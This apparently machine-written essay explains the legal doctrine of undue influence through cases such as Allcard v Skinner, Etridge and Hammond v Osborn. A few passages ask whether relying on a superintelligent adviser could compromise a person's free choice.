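# Undue influence: when the law sets aside choices shaped by a dominant adviser, and what that implies for superintelligent advice

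## What undue influence is, and the question a superior adviser raises

Undue influence is a doctrine of English law that Australia, the United States and other common-law countries share. It allows a court to undo a gift, contract or will because someone the maker trusted, depended on or feared shaped the decision to make it. Even if the maker was a capable adult who had not been deceived, understood the document and wanted to sign it, the court may undo it because of how she came to want it.

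English law students usually meet this puzzle in the case of Miss Allcard. She was 26 when her priest introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood in London. She joined in 1870, accepted a vow of poverty and a rule of obedience, and over the next few years gave the Mother Superior almost everything she had inherited from her father. Allen (2022) recounts in *Allcard v Skinner* that nobody pressed her to join or to stay, and that the money went to the religious and charitable work both women had in mind. One judge did think that she must have felt some obligation to give, and that the Mother Superior expected it of her. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed an unusually intelligent woman who had taken good, though not legal, advice. She had left the sisterhood in 1879 and sued in 1885 to get her property back. The trial judge ruled against her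 because he thought she had given with "intelligent intention". The Court of Appeal disagreed about the gifts, and held that she could have recovered the railway stock at issue in the appeal if she had asked in time, but she had waited six years, so she lost.

Ms Thorne came to Australia to marry Mr Kennedy, a wealthy property developer she had met on a website for potential brides. Very shortly before the wedding, he insisted that she sign a pre-nuptial agreement. An independent lawyer told her emphatically that it was "entirely inappropriate" and that she should not sign. She signed it anyway, and after the wedding she signed a second agreement, again against advice. Given what her lawyer had told her, she can hardly have misunderstood what she was signing. The High Court of Australia (2017) noted the trial judge's finding that she would have no job, visa, home or community if the relationship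 ended. The court unanimously decided that the agreements should not stand, and five of its judges gave undue influence as one of their reasons, according to the University of Melbourne's case note *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017).

### Some terms

A gift is a transfer of property for nothing in return. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce, normally one in which each side gives or promises something. A will is a document in which a person, the testator, directs who gets her property when she dies. It has no effect until then, and she can revoke it whenever she likes. Any of these can be challenged for undue influence, though judges apply a separate and stricter rule to wills.

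Capacity is the legal ability to make a decision, and the standard is lower than people often expect. In *Gibbons v. Wright* (1954), the High Court of Australia required each party to be able to understand the general nature of what they were doing in the particular transaction, and declined to set a general standard of sanity. Someone may therefore have the capacity to sell a bicycle but not to rearrange a family estate. Miss Allcard and Ms Thorne would easily have met this standard.

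Equity is the body of rules that the English Court of Chancery developed alongside the common law of the ordinary royal courts, for cases in which the common law gave no remedy and conscience seemed to demand one. Because undue influence belongs to equity, it makes a gift or contract voidable rather than void. A void act never had any legal effect, while a voidable act is good until the person entitled to undo it does so, typically by asking a court to set it aside and order the return of what changed hands. The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and its responsibilities*, a commentary on Miss Allcard's case, explained that judges would not treat an enthusiast's gift as void, but that she could ask for it back once she had freed herself from the religious impression that produced it. If she is still content with the gift, it stands. If she changes her mind and then does nothing for years, she may lose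 the right to recover it, as Miss Allcard did.

### Duress, fraud, incapacity and unconscionable dealing

Courts undo transactions on several other grounds, and it helps to see what undue influence adds to them.

Duress is about threats. A man who signs over his shop because the buyer has threatened to have him beaten can escape the sale for duress. Judges originally limited duress to personal violence and similar physical coercion, but they have since widened it to cover much of what once counted only as undue influence by threats.

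Fraud, in its everyday sense, involves false statements. In an American suit of the 1880s, reported in the Federal Reporter, a woman signed a deed giving away property because the man who received it said he needed her written authority to handle some business for her. She thought she was signing a power of attorney, a document that lets one person act for another. Equity lawyers also use "fraud" in a wider sense that requires no lie, and the judges in Miss Allcard's case found none. *Under the influence?* (Adkinson, 2008) uses this wider sense when it calls undue influence an "equitable species of fraud".

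Incapacity is the inability to make the decision at all. For example, an old man with advanced dementia might sign over his house without understanding that it will no longer be his. The doctrine of undue influence has a different purpose, and Adkinson quotes Lord Hobhouse, one of the judges in the leading English case, to explain it: "It is their weakness which is being protected not their inability to comprehend."

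Unconscionable dealing is the exploitation of a weakness that the stronger party knows about. In *Contract Law*, McKendrick (2022) describes a case in which two people who were due to inherit shares of an estate sold them in advance, for £170 and £270. Their only adviser was an inexperienced solicitor who was also acting for the buyer. An actuary later valued one of the shares at £475 at the date of sale, and the court set the sale aside. The buyer in such a case may be a stranger with no influence over the seller's judgment. He needs only to see that the seller is badly placed to protect himself, and to profit from it.

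These grounds overlap, and judges can disagree about which applies to the same facts. The trial judge in Ms Thorne's case set her agreements aside for duress. The first appeal court found no duress, undue influence or unconscionable conduct. The High Court plurality then found both undue influence and unconscionable conduct. Still, each of the neighbouring grounds rests on something fairly concrete that an outsider could identify, such as a threat or a lie. Miss Allcard's gifts involved nothing like that, so any challenge to them had to rest on her relationship with the woman who received them and how it had affected her wishes.

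### "How the intention was produced"

Lord Eldon, who headed the Court of Chancery as Lord Chancellor, gave the doctrine its central question in *Huguenin v Baseley* in 1807, when he asked "how the intention was produced". The donor meant to give and knew that she was giving, so a judge who asked only whether she intended the gift would have to uphold it. Radcliffe Chambers' *Undue Influence and Duress* (2019), a set of notes by barristers, treats this point as basic: a donor can really intend a transaction even though someone produced the intention by improper means.

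Eighty years later both sides argued over the phrase in Miss Allcard's case. Her counsel relied on it and claimed that the sisterhood aimed to replace the individual's will with the Mother Superior's until the individual became "a mere cipher". Counsel for the Mother Superior answered that *Huguenin* concerned a person who used influence for his own benefit, whereas his client had kept nothing for herself. The Court of Appeal did not uphold the gifts on that ground. In a passage that Allen quotes, Lord Justice Bowen said the rule was a fetter on the conscience of the person who receives the gift, not a limit on what a donor may do.

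Lord Eldon's question is difficult because other people influence most of our intentions. Spouses persuade each other to move house, and a good salesman can make a customer want a car he had never thought of buying. A judge needs some way to tell which influences are objectionable. The modern English answer comes from *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The decision covered eight appeals, each of which began when a wife offered a bank her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. In seven, the bank was trying to take possession of the home, and the wife replied that her husband had obtained her signature by undue influence. In the eighth, the wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

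Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, observed that people constantly try to influence one another and that the courts intervene only when someone uses unacceptable means. Influence is undue when the consent it secures "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He added that it was impossible to be more precise because people gain and use influence over one another in too many different ways.

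This is not much help as a definition. A judge who wants to know whether a wife's consent was free learns that influence is undue when it would be unfair to treat her consent as free. The formula also doesn't separate the state of the influenced person's will from the behaviour of the person who influenced it, and there might be a problem with one but not the other. Miss Allcard's will may have been dominated by someone who behaved perfectly well. The test gets its content from the description of the cases that follows it.

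Lord Nicholls described two broad forms of unacceptable conduct. The first is open pressure or coercion, such as an unlawful threat, which now overlaps with duress. The second arises when one person has gained influence or ascendancy over another and takes unfair advantage of that relationship. His example was a Victorian father, short of money, who persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts.

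Abuse of a relationship can happen without any persuasion that a witness could describe. Lord Nicholls explained that one person may be disposed to agree to whatever the other proposes, typically when she has trusted him to look after her affairs and he betrays that trust by putting his own interests first. He may do no more than hand her a form and suggest that she sign it. Judges will therefore presume the influence, without direct proof, when the facts look suspicious enough.

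Lord Nicholls refused to list the relationships that can give rise to such abuse. He agreed with Sir Guenter Treitel, who wrote a standard textbook on contract, that what matters is whether one person placed enough trust and confidence in the other, whatever the relationship is called. A banker, for instance, does not normally have that kind of influence over a customer but may in exceptional cases. Lord Nicholls added that trust and confidence do not cover every case, since a person can exploit someone vulnerable who never trusted him. Judges had also used "reliance" and "dependence" to describe the weaker side, and "ascendancy", "domination" and "control" to describe the stronger. He thought that each term had its place but none was complete, and that there was "no single touchstone".

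He also said that a person may fully understand a transaction, perhaps because an outside solicitor has explained it to her, and still be acting under someone's undue influence. He added that the transaction need not be bad for her. The House of Lords had decided in an earlier case that disadvantage is not essential to the claim, although people seldom go to court over a deal that did them no harm.

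This open texture causes confusion. In 2004, less than three years after the 374-paragraph decision in *Etridge*, Lord Justice Mummery complained in the Court of Appeal of "continuing confusions" about when courts will step in. Radcliffe Chambers quote his remark at the head of their notes. Even so, *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a practitioner's review that also covers a Supreme Court judgment of June 2025, still lists *Etridge* among the most prominent authorities.

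### A superior adviser

Lord Nicholls was thinking of husbands and fathers, but several of his descriptions would also fit a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including advising and persuading. People would trust such a system, quite possibly with good reason, and would come to depend on it for decisions they could no longer make as well alone. A client who doubts her solicitor can consult another, but a second opinion from a human would be little help in checking a superintelligence's advice. Such a system would be a dominant adviser, one whom the advised person trusts and cannot match or check in knowledge or skill.

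Other parts of the doctrine are harder to apply to AI advice. In Lord Nicholls's typical case, the trusted person prefers his own interests. An AI system might have no interests of its own, although its advice could serve those of the company that offers it to the public. Even good advice may still be open to challenge if a transaction can be voidable without being disadvantageous.

A superintelligent adviser would also make an old distinction between persuasion and command harder to apply. In "Allcard v. Skinner", a letter to *The Spectator* in July 1887, a correspondent defending the Court of Appeal argued that the judges had drawn this distinction, separating "opinion accepted" from "law imposed". Miss Allcard had promised to obey, so her case fell on the side of command. Someone who consults a superintelligence has made no such promise. But if she has found over the years that it is nearly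 always right, and she cannot follow its reasoning, she may come to treat each recommendation as final. It is then unclear whether she is accepting an opinion or following something closer to an order.

Suppose a competent adult asks a superintelligence whether to sell her house. It advises her to sell, and it neither lies to her nor threatens her. She understands what a sale is and what she will be left with, but she cannot judge whether the reasons for selling are good, and she sells because the system recommended it. The legal question is whether she could later have the sale set aside because of how her intention was produced. There is also the question of whether the decision to sell was her own, which would remain even if no court would hear her. The answers may differ. Miss Allcard lost her case because she waited too long, but the delay cannot have changed whose decision it was to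 give the railway stock away in 1874.

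## How courts come to presume undue influence in gifts and contracts

Someone who claims that another person's influence led her to make a gift will often have trouble proving it. Suppose a man has managed his mother's money for ten years. He brings her a transfer form, and she signs it because she signs whatever he brings. She cannot prove that he pressed her, because he didn't. If judges insisted on direct evidence, she would lose, and so would most people whose trust someone had quietly abused.

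Judges deal with this problem by drawing an inference. If the mother shows that her son was in a position to sway her decisions and that the transfer is hard to explain in ordinary ways, the court will infer that he abused his influence unless he produces evidence that he didn't. This is called presumed undue influence. The inference may be wrong, because some people do want to give their sons a great deal of money, so the conditions for drawing it matter.

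### The relationship of influence

In some cases the claimant need only prove what the relationship was. Lord Nicholls's examples, in a passage of *Etridge* that Hill reproduces, were parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. A client who gives her solicitor a flat does not have to show that she trusted him. The court assumes that he had influence over her, and he cannot rebut this assumption with evidence that she was headstrong and never listened to anyone.

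Lord Nicholls said that the law presumes "irrebuttably" that a solicitor has influence over a client, and the word has caused some confusion. Lusina Ho (2002), in *Undue Influence: When and How it Matters to Banks and Solicitors*, takes him to mean only that the solicitor cannot deny having influence, but can still show that he did not abuse it. A Hong Kong judge had suggested the same reading. It is hard to dispute, because if the law also presumed abuse irrebuttably, no solicitor could keep a substantial gift from a client, however scrupulously he had behaved.

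A relationship belongs in this group when one side is typically vulnerable and dependent, and would not normally be expected to make large gifts to the other. For example, patients depend on their doctors but don't usually give them houses.

The second feature explains why marriage is outside the group. A wife may depend on her husband at least as much as a client depends on a solicitor, but there is nothing strange about her giving him a large share of her property, as Sir Owen Dixon pointed out in the Australian case of *Yerkey v Jones* (1939). If judges presumed influence in every marriage, they would treat ordinary affection as a ground for suspicion. A wife can still prove that her husband had influence over her and misused it. Lord Nicholls thought it normal for a husband to talk up the prospects of his business. But a husband abuses his influence if his wife has left their finances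 to him and he makes a choice for both of them that puts his interests ahead of hers.

Bankers are normally outside the group because a customer can be expected to know that the bank lends money for its own profit. *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975) was one exception. An elderly farmer pledged his farmhouse to support his son's failing company. He relied on the bank's manager for advice about the pledge, and the manager knew this. The Court of Appeal set the transaction aside.

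The classes are rough, and judges sometimes have to narrow them. A parent normally has influence over a young child, but Ho describes a Singapore case in which the judge refused to apply the presumption between an elderly father and adult sons who had lived independently for decades. Lord Nicholls's examples omit religious adviser and follower, although judges have long treated that relationship as one of the classes, and Allen traces the modern rule to Miss Allcard's case. Ridge (2003), in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, found that Australian judges now seldom rely on this automatic presumption and look instead at how much influence the particular adviser had. She thinks there is a good argument for abolishing the automatic classes. This would spare some innocent solicitors and priests an awkward trial, but a client who had trusted her solicitor completely would have to prove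 that trust.

A claimant whose relationship falls outside the recognised classes has to prove influence from the facts of the case. In *Johnson v Buttress* (1936), which sets the Australian test, an illiterate man of 67 gave land, without legal advice, to a woman who had looked after his business affairs. After he died, his son challenged the gift, and the High Court of Australia agreed that the circumstances raised a presumption of undue influence, which she had failed to rebut.

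Recently formed trust can be enough to raise the presumption. Ridge describes the case of Mrs Hartigan, who was 36, married and pregnant with her third child when she gave her farm, her only substantial asset, to the International Society for Krishna Consciousness. Nobody in the movement had an earlier relationship of influence with her, and she had reached her views about giving up possessions largely from her own reading of its scriptures. The judge found that nobody had tried to take advantage of her. But she had come to trust the two representatives she dealt with while arranging the gift, and he held that this was enough to raise the presumption and set the gift aside.

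Influence can also arise from dependency without trust. Mackenzie and Nair, in a textbook chapter on undue influence, cite *Macklin v Dowsett* (2004), where Mr Dowsett faced losing his home unless he granted the Macklins an option, meaning a right to acquire property later on agreed terms. The Court of Appeal found a relationship of dependency. The Macklins' power over whether he kept his home was enough, even if he did not trust them.

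### The transaction that calls for explanation

Before a court will presume undue influence, the claimant must point to something about the transaction that suggests abuse of influence, as well as showing that the influence existed. Lord Nicholls said that judges would deserve ridicule if they presumed undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a birthday present or a patient paid a doctor's bill.

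The usual test comes from Lord Justice Lindley's judgment in Miss Allcard's case. He asked whether the gift was too large to be explained by "friendship, relationship, charity, or other ordinary motives on which ordinary men act". A daughter's gift of a watch to her father easily passes this test. If she gives him her only house and moves into a rented room, the court will ask for an explanation. Whether a gift needs explaining depends on what the giver has and on what people in that relationship usually do for one another, so there is no fixed threshold.

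For some years English judges used the phrase "manifest disadvantage". Lord Scarman used it in *National Westminster Bank v Morgan* (1985), where he held that the transaction must be seriously disadvantageous to the influenced person. The phrase works well enough for a large gift or a sale at half price, but it caused trouble when wives pledged their homes to support their husbands' businesses. Such a wife takes on a serious risk and gets nothing directly in return, but the business may well pay for the family's food, so she has every reason to want it to survive. Judges repeatedly struggled to say whether the deal was manifestly to her disadvantage.

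In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls dropped the label "manifest disadvantage" and went back to Lindley's test. He then held that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for explanation, because wives often have good reasons to give one, but that an unusual guarantee may.

Ho sees little benefit in replacing "manifest disadvantage" with "calls for explanation". A judge still has to compare what the wife stands to lose with what one might expect in a marriage, and people can still disagree about when the loss goes beyond that. On her view, "calls for explanation" only describes the result of the comparison, whereas judges applying "manifest disadvantage" at least knew what to look for. Lord Nicholls settled the problem of wives' guarantees by ruling on them directly, which he could have done under the old wording.

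She is right that the new test is vague, but it does differ from the old one. A test of "disadvantage" encourages a judge to compare what the giver gained with what she lost, and every gift looks bad by that comparison. Under Lindley's test, the judge looks at motives, and so can accept that a woman has made herself much poorer and still find nothing suspicious in it, for example because she gave the money to a husband she loved.

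Another objection is that the requirement should not exist, because a carer who bullies an old man out of £50 behaves just as badly as one who bullies him out of £50,000. Allen finds the arguments for abandoning the requirement persuasive for this kind of reason. Counsel in *Etridge* asked the House of Lords to abandon it, but Lord Nicholls declined. I think the best reply to the objection is that the old man can still recover his £50 if he proves what the carer did. He loses only the benefit of the presumption, which is reasonable because a gift of £50 is very weak evidence that anyone did anything wrong.

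The size of a transaction matters again later in the trial, when, according to Lord Nicholls, a greater disadvantage to the vulnerable person requires a more convincing explanation.

### What moves to the other side

Once the claimant has proved the relationship and the suspicious transaction, the other party must produce evidence or lose. He will typically try to show that the claimant made up her own mind, often by pointing to independent advice she received.

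English lawyers distinguish the legal burden of proof, which is to persuade the judge by the end of the trial, from the evidential burden, which is to come forward with something for the judge to consider. According to Lord Nicholls, the presumption shifts only the evidential burden. The claimant must still persuade the judge, on all the evidence, that undue influence occurred. Lord Nicholls compared the presumption to a rule that judges use in accident cases. If a sack of flour falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the judge will infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, and the owner then needs to offer an explanation. But the injured man's claim is still for carelessness, and the evidence may show that the owner was not careless.

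"Presumed undue influence" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because it describes a way of proving abuse rather than a separate kind. A claimant whose transaction does not call for explanation can still win by proving directly that someone abused her trust. Ridge noted that this account brings the two forms of undue influence closer together, and hoped that Australian judges would not adopt it.

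English judges have kept to the two requirements from *Etridge*. In *Nature Resorts v First Citizens Bank* (2022), the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries, applied them in a dispute over a bank's security for a loan. Hill counts the decision among the most prominent on the subject.

Lord Nicholls said that when the defendant fails to rebut the presumption, the court infers that he preferred his own interests and did not behave fairly. That account fits the dishonest solicitor but not the Mother Superior in Miss Allcard's case, whom the judges thought entirely honest.

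### Miss Allcard's gifts

Miss Allcard joined the sisterhood in stages. A London correspondent for New Zealand's *Evening Star* wrote in 1887 (archived online at Papers Past) that she met the Mother Superior, Miss Skinner, in June 1868 and enrolled the next day as an associate, which meant visiting the poor while living at home. She became a postulant, or candidate for membership, about eighteen months later and a full sister in August 1871.

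The rules required a sister to treat the voice of the Superior as the voice of God, and to listen to reproof on her knees without defending herself. She had to give up all her property, though not necessarily to the sisterhood. New sisters were read a text saying that it mattered little who received their things, so long as they parted with them for good. Miss Allcard could have given everything to a hospital, but she gave it to Miss Skinner and also made a will in her favour.

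Allen puts Miss Allcard's whole claim at £10,171, and estimates that this is roughly £1.35 million in 2020 prices. The trial judge, Mr Justice Kekewich, examined six gifts of money totalling £8,500, made between 1871 and 1876. The remaining £1,671 corresponds to the railway stock that she transferred in 1874. According to the *Evening Star*, she was willing to allow the sisterhood about £2,000 for her board and lodging.

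By the time Miss Allcard sued, the sisterhood had spent most of the money on the poor and on its buildings. She had helped to spend it, and The Spectator reported that she had gone on signing cheques for years. On appeal she asked only for the railway stock, which Miss Skinner still held.

Miss Allcard's relationship with Miss Skinner was clearly one of influence, since she had promised to obey her. She gave away nearly everything she owned, so the gifts plainly called for explanation. Miss Skinner could not give one that satisfied the Court of Appeal, mainly because the sisterhood's rules forbade Miss Allcard to seek outside advice without Miss Skinner's permission.

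Kekewich had reached the opposite conclusion by focusing on the period before Miss Allcard joined. By then she knew the rules, had written letters declaring that she would devote herself and her future to the work, and had heard the views of her brother, a barrister. In his view, she decided freely at the outset, and the later gifts only carried out that decision. Lord Justice Bowen replied that the court should look at her condition when she made each gift. By 1874 she had lived under the rule of obedience for about three years. She had told Miss Skinner more than once that she wished to leave, and was told in reply that she was bound for life.

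Bowen's approach seems better, because a person can freely enter a relationship and then lose much of her freedom inside it. Choosing the relationship does not show that she chose everything she did afterwards. Still, Kekewich had a point that if a woman decides with a clear head to give away her fortune, and then does so, it is a little odd to say that someone else produced the intention.

None of this depended on bad behaviour by Miss Skinner. The only pressure Lindley found came from the vows and rules. Lord Justice Cotton said the court was intervening on grounds of public policy, to prevent abuse of such relationships, and not because the recipient had done wrong. Ridge could find no Australian decision in which, as here, the giver and the recipient shared charitable aims and the recipient gained nothing for herself.

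Because the gifts were voidable, however, they stood until Miss Allcard acted to undo them. She left the sisterhood in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic. From then on, Miss Skinner had no authority over her, and she was free to ask for her property back. The *Evening Star* suggests that she thought of suing after another former sister, a Miss Merriman, recovered hers. Miss Allcard made her claim in March 1885 and sued in August.

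Lindley and Bowen held that her claim came too late, while Cotton would have allowed it in part. The majority relied on two related grounds, laches and acquiescence. Laches is delay so long that a remedy would be unfair, and acquiescence is accepting a state of affairs that one is free to challenge. The six years after she left the sisterhood counted against her, but her years in it did not, since someone still under another person's influence can hardly be blamed for failing to complain. The longer a free person leaves a gift alone, the more it looks as though she has decided to let it stand, and the recipient will meanwhile have made plans that depend on keeping it.

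The Spectator reported that her first Catholic director had talked her out of reclaiming the money. If so, some of the silence that lost her the case resulted from a priest's advice, which makes the decision a bit less comfortable, though this priest did not gain from the advice.

### Proving the influence directly

A claimant who can prove what the influencer did can claim actual undue influence and does not need the presumption. According to Ho, she must show that the other person was able to influence her, that he did so unduly, and that this led her into the transaction. She does not have to prove a threat or deliberate concealment. The Court of Appeal held in 2002 that she also does not have to prove that she would have refused without his influence.

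In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* (1993), the House of Lords held that disadvantage is not essential. Mr Pitt wanted to borrow against the family home to buy shares, and he pressured his wife until she gave in. Lord Browne-Wilkinson compared her to the victim of a fraud. A man who tricks someone into selling a painting cannot keep it by proving that he paid a fair price, and a husband who bullies his wife into signing cannot hold her to the deal by proving that it was fair.

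Disadvantage matters in a presumed case because an unusually bad bargain is evidence that something went wrong. A claimant who can already prove that something went wrong does not need that evidence. Mrs Pitt nevertheless lost against the lender, because it was her husband who had exercised the undue influence, and the lender, which thought it was making an ordinary joint loan to a married couple, had no reason to suspect him.

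### The American contract rule

American contract law puts more weight on persuasion. Section 177 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies her in assuming that he will not act against her welfare. If the other party to the contract persuaded her in this way, she can set the contract aside. If a third person did, she can set it aside unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and has given value or relied materially on the deal.

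Many American courts also presume undue influence when someone profits from a position of trust. But a claimant who relied on section 177 alone would need to identify some unfair persuasion, which Miss Allcard would have struggled to do.

The best-known description of unfair persuasion comes from a California case, *Odorizzi v Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, for homosexual activity, which was then a crime in the state. After they questioned and released him, the school superintendent and his principal came to his flat. By his account, he had not slept for forty hours. They said that they had his interests at heart, that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the affair unless he resigned at once. He resigned. A court later dismissed the criminal charges, and he asked for his job back.

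The appeal court rejected his claims of duress and fraud, but held that his account, if true, could amount to undue influence. It looked for two things, which were undue susceptibility in the person persuaded and excessive pressure from the persuader. To help identify the pressure, which it called overpersuasion, it listed seven signs:

- discussing the transaction at an unusual or inappropriate time;
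- completing it in an unusual place;
- insisting on finishing the business at once;
- heavy emphasis on the dangers of delay;
- several persuaders working on one person;
- the absence of outside advisers on the weaker side;
- telling the weaker side that there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

The court reasoned that persuasion may become excessive when several of these items occur together. No single item is decisive, and most also occur in lawful sales. The decision allowed Odorizzi to try to prove his allegations about the two officials, but did not establish that they were true.

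This list is much easier to apply than Lord Nicholls's remarks about free will, because a witness can say what time the superintendent arrived and whether he mentioned lawyers. It is also much narrower, since the son who hands his mother a transfer form over breakfast shows perhaps one of the seven signs.

### Should vulnerability matter?

Boyle (2023), in *Undoing Undue Influence*, proposes that American courts stop inquiring into the mind of the person influenced and drop vulnerability as an element of the claim. A claimant now has to show both that she was vulnerable and that someone influenced her improperly. Boyle argues that the inquiry into vulnerability has let judges' subjective impressions into their decisions and has repeatedly caused problems, and that the doctrine has been losing its usefulness for decades.

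This view has some merit. Two judges can hear the same evidence about an anxious, well-educated woman and disagree about whether she was vulnerable, and neither has a good way to check. The inquiry can also be unpleasant for the claimant, who may have to convince a court that she was weak before she can get her money back. Evidence about what the other party said and did is usually firmer.

The effect of pressure depends greatly on the person subjected to it. A demand for an answer by tonight is a minor irritation to a property developer with a lawyer on the phone, but it may be irresistible to a man who, like Odorizzi, has just been released by the police and has not slept. If judges ignored this difference, they would have to either condemn a good deal of ordinary hard selling or leave Odorizzi without a remedy. They would also still have to make a subjective judgment about how much pressure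 is excessive.

The proposal also does little for people who trusted so completely that nobody needed to press them. There may be no misconduct to find, so their claims depend on the state they were in. English law avoids some of the difficulty that worries Boyle by presuming influence in the established classes of relationship, so a client in one of them does not have to prove her own state of mind. A woman in Mrs Hartigan's position must still prove that she came to trust the people she dealt with, but the presumption reduces the guesswork about vulnerability without requiring judges to treat everyone as equally easy to influence.

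## How the presumption is answered, and what independent advice must do

Once a judge has presumed undue influence, the recipient of the gift has to produce evidence that the giver made up his own mind. The Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) is the clearest modern example of what that takes. Sir Martin Nourse, who gave the main judgment, quoted a 1961 case in saying that the giver must have acted "only after full, free and informed thought about it".

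An older and longer version of the test comes from Lord Justice Cotton's judgment in Miss Allcard's case. He looked for a "spontaneous act" by a donor whose circumstances allowed him to exercise an independent will. Cotton did not mention information, so the recipient's barrister in *Hammond* argued at trial that the word "informed" added to the true test. He dropped the argument on appeal, and Nourse thought he was right to. A donor can hardly exercise an independent will over a gift if he doesn't know what he is giving away or what position he will be in afterwards.

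### Mr Pritler's gift

Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher and bachelor of 72, lived alone in Essex and had trouble getting about. Around Easter 1998 a neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him clinging to the railings outside a supermarket and helped him home. She began doing his shopping and having tea with him. That July she found him collapsed under his kitchen table, two days after an accident. By the time he left hospital in October, she thought of herself as something like a daughter to him. She provided two of his meals a day, and he signed a form that let her draw on his current account, which she used mainly for his bills and food.

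After Mr Pritler came home, he told her that he had some savings and would like her to have them. She said nothing. He raised the subject twice more over the next year, and she let it pass each time. In September 1999 he fell again and went back into hospital. That evening he told her that he wanted her to have all his investments, that the papers were in his bureau, and that she should cash everything in and keep the money. This time she did as he suggested. Her son, a former bank branch manager, helped her go through the papers, and in October she received £297,005 by four cheques, three of which Mr Pritler had signed.

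The money was about 91.6% of his liquid assets. He still had a house worth about £130,000, some £27,000 in cash and an income of about £14,000 a year. But cashing in the investments had exposed him to a prospective tax bill of £49,670.92, far more than the cash he had left. Mrs Osborn had asked him whether he was sure, but she never told him the total, how much of his savings it represented, or that he might owe tax. She said in evidence that she was "flabbergasted" when her son added up the figures. Mr Pritler died that November without a will, and one of his cousins, Mrs Hammond, sued to recover the money for his estate.

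Mrs Osborn's side conceded that the relationship and the size of the gift raised the presumption, so the dispute was over whether she had answered it. The trial judge, Mr Justice Mackay, thought she had. He found that she was essentially truthful and that the idea had come entirely from Mr Pritler, who had been thinking about it for nearly a year. Although Mr Pritler's memory was fading, he had bought the investments fairly recently and knew they were substantial. He was fond of Mrs Osborn, knew she was unhappy in her marriage, and wanted her to have enough money to leave her husband and set up her own home. His ties to his relatives were very weak. The judge accepted that the tax consequences were "disastrous", but he could not imagine Mrs Osborn leaving Mr Pritler to pay the bill himself.

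All three judges in the Court of Appeal held that the gift could not stand, despite these good reasons for thinking that Mr Pritler wanted to make it. Nourse pointed out that Mr Pritler never learned even roughly how large the gift was, and that nobody had considered whether he would have enough left to live on. Lord Justice Ward said that Mrs Osborn may well have been willing to pay the tax bill, but there was no evidence that she had told Mr Pritler so, and a promise he never heard could not have affected his decision. Mr Pritler had raised the idea of the gift himself, but this showed only that she had not pressed him, and the presumption does not depend on pressure.

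Her barrister mainly argued that a recipient who has behaved properly has answered the presumption. Nourse rejected this, relying on Cotton's point in Miss Allcard's case that the court need not find any wrongdoing. He also doubted that this recipient's behaviour was beyond criticism. After Mr Pritler's death she had twice told the solicitor dealing with the estate that she had no papers relating to it, though the trial judge accepted that her husband had ordered her to keep quiet.

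Ward went further and called the gift, looked at objectively, "an irrational decision, not a good one". This is harder to accept, because a man with no close family might sensibly prefer the neighbour who feeds him to three cousins. The size of the gift had already helped to raise the presumption. If judges also treat it as a sign that the donor was not thinking properly, a carer will find it very hard to keep a large gift. The better ground for setting the gift aside is that Mr Pritler could not weigh up a sum that nobody had mentioned to him.

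Ward also quoted a textbook, *Snell's Equity*: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence." Yet most of what the court held against the gift was a lack of understanding. The two are connected here, because a man in hospital who relies on one person to deal with his papers knows only what she tells him about his finances. Nourse was prepared to assume that a recipient might explain a gift so fully that the donor needed no other adviser, but he could say only that "perhaps there has been a case" of that kind.

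### What the adviser has to know

The recipient usually answers the presumption by showing that the giver had independent advice, meaning advice from someone free of the recipient's control and interests. Such advice is not compulsory, but in the Privy Council's *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1928), Lord Hailsham described it as the most obvious way to prove a free decision and said that in some cases it may be the only way.

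The donor, an elderly woman who could not read, gave land in Singapore to her nephew, who managed all her affairs. She saw a lawyer first, and *Fiduciary Relationships*, a lawyers' note on the case, describes him as acting in good faith. According to a digest, *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar*, he established that she understood the deed and was entering into it freely. The gift still failed, because he did not ask enough questions to discover that she was giving away almost everything she owned, and he did not suggest leaving the land to her nephew by will instead. A will would have let her keep the land for life and change her mind if her nephew treated her badly.

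The lawyer asked about the document but should also have asked about the woman's circumstances. Someone can understand that a deed transfers land without having considered what she will live on afterwards. *Reconsidering Independent Advice* (Maher and Puttick, 2020) describes the Privy Council's standard as the advice a competent and honest adviser would give if he were acting solely in her interests. An adviser can't meet that standard unless he knows the important facts and can see what is wrong with the proposal.

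### Advice that the client ignores

A donor may go ahead with a gift even if an adviser who knows all the facts tells her it is a mistake. In *Re Coomber* (1911), Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton said that a competent adult needs someone outside the relationship to explain the nature and consequences of the act, but that independent advice does not mean "independent and competent approval".

In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls adopted this passage in *Etridge* to correct the Court of Appeal's stricter view. The Court of Appeal had said that a solicitor must satisfy himself that his client is free from improper influence, and that the transaction is one she could sensibly enter if she were free. If he was not satisfied and she insisted, he should refuse to act. Lord Nicholls thought this came close to giving the solicitor a veto. A wife may enter a financially unwise transaction for her own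 reasons, and her solicitor should withdraw only when it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her.

*Thorne v Kennedy* seems at first to conflict with this, because Ms Thorne had very good advice. The High Court of Australia recounted that, about eleven days before the wedding, Mr Kennedy told her they were going to see solicitors about an agreement, and that there would be no wedding unless she signed it. He took her to an independent specialist in family law and waited outside in the car. By then he had flown her parents and sister to Australia, the guests had their invitations, and her dress was ready.

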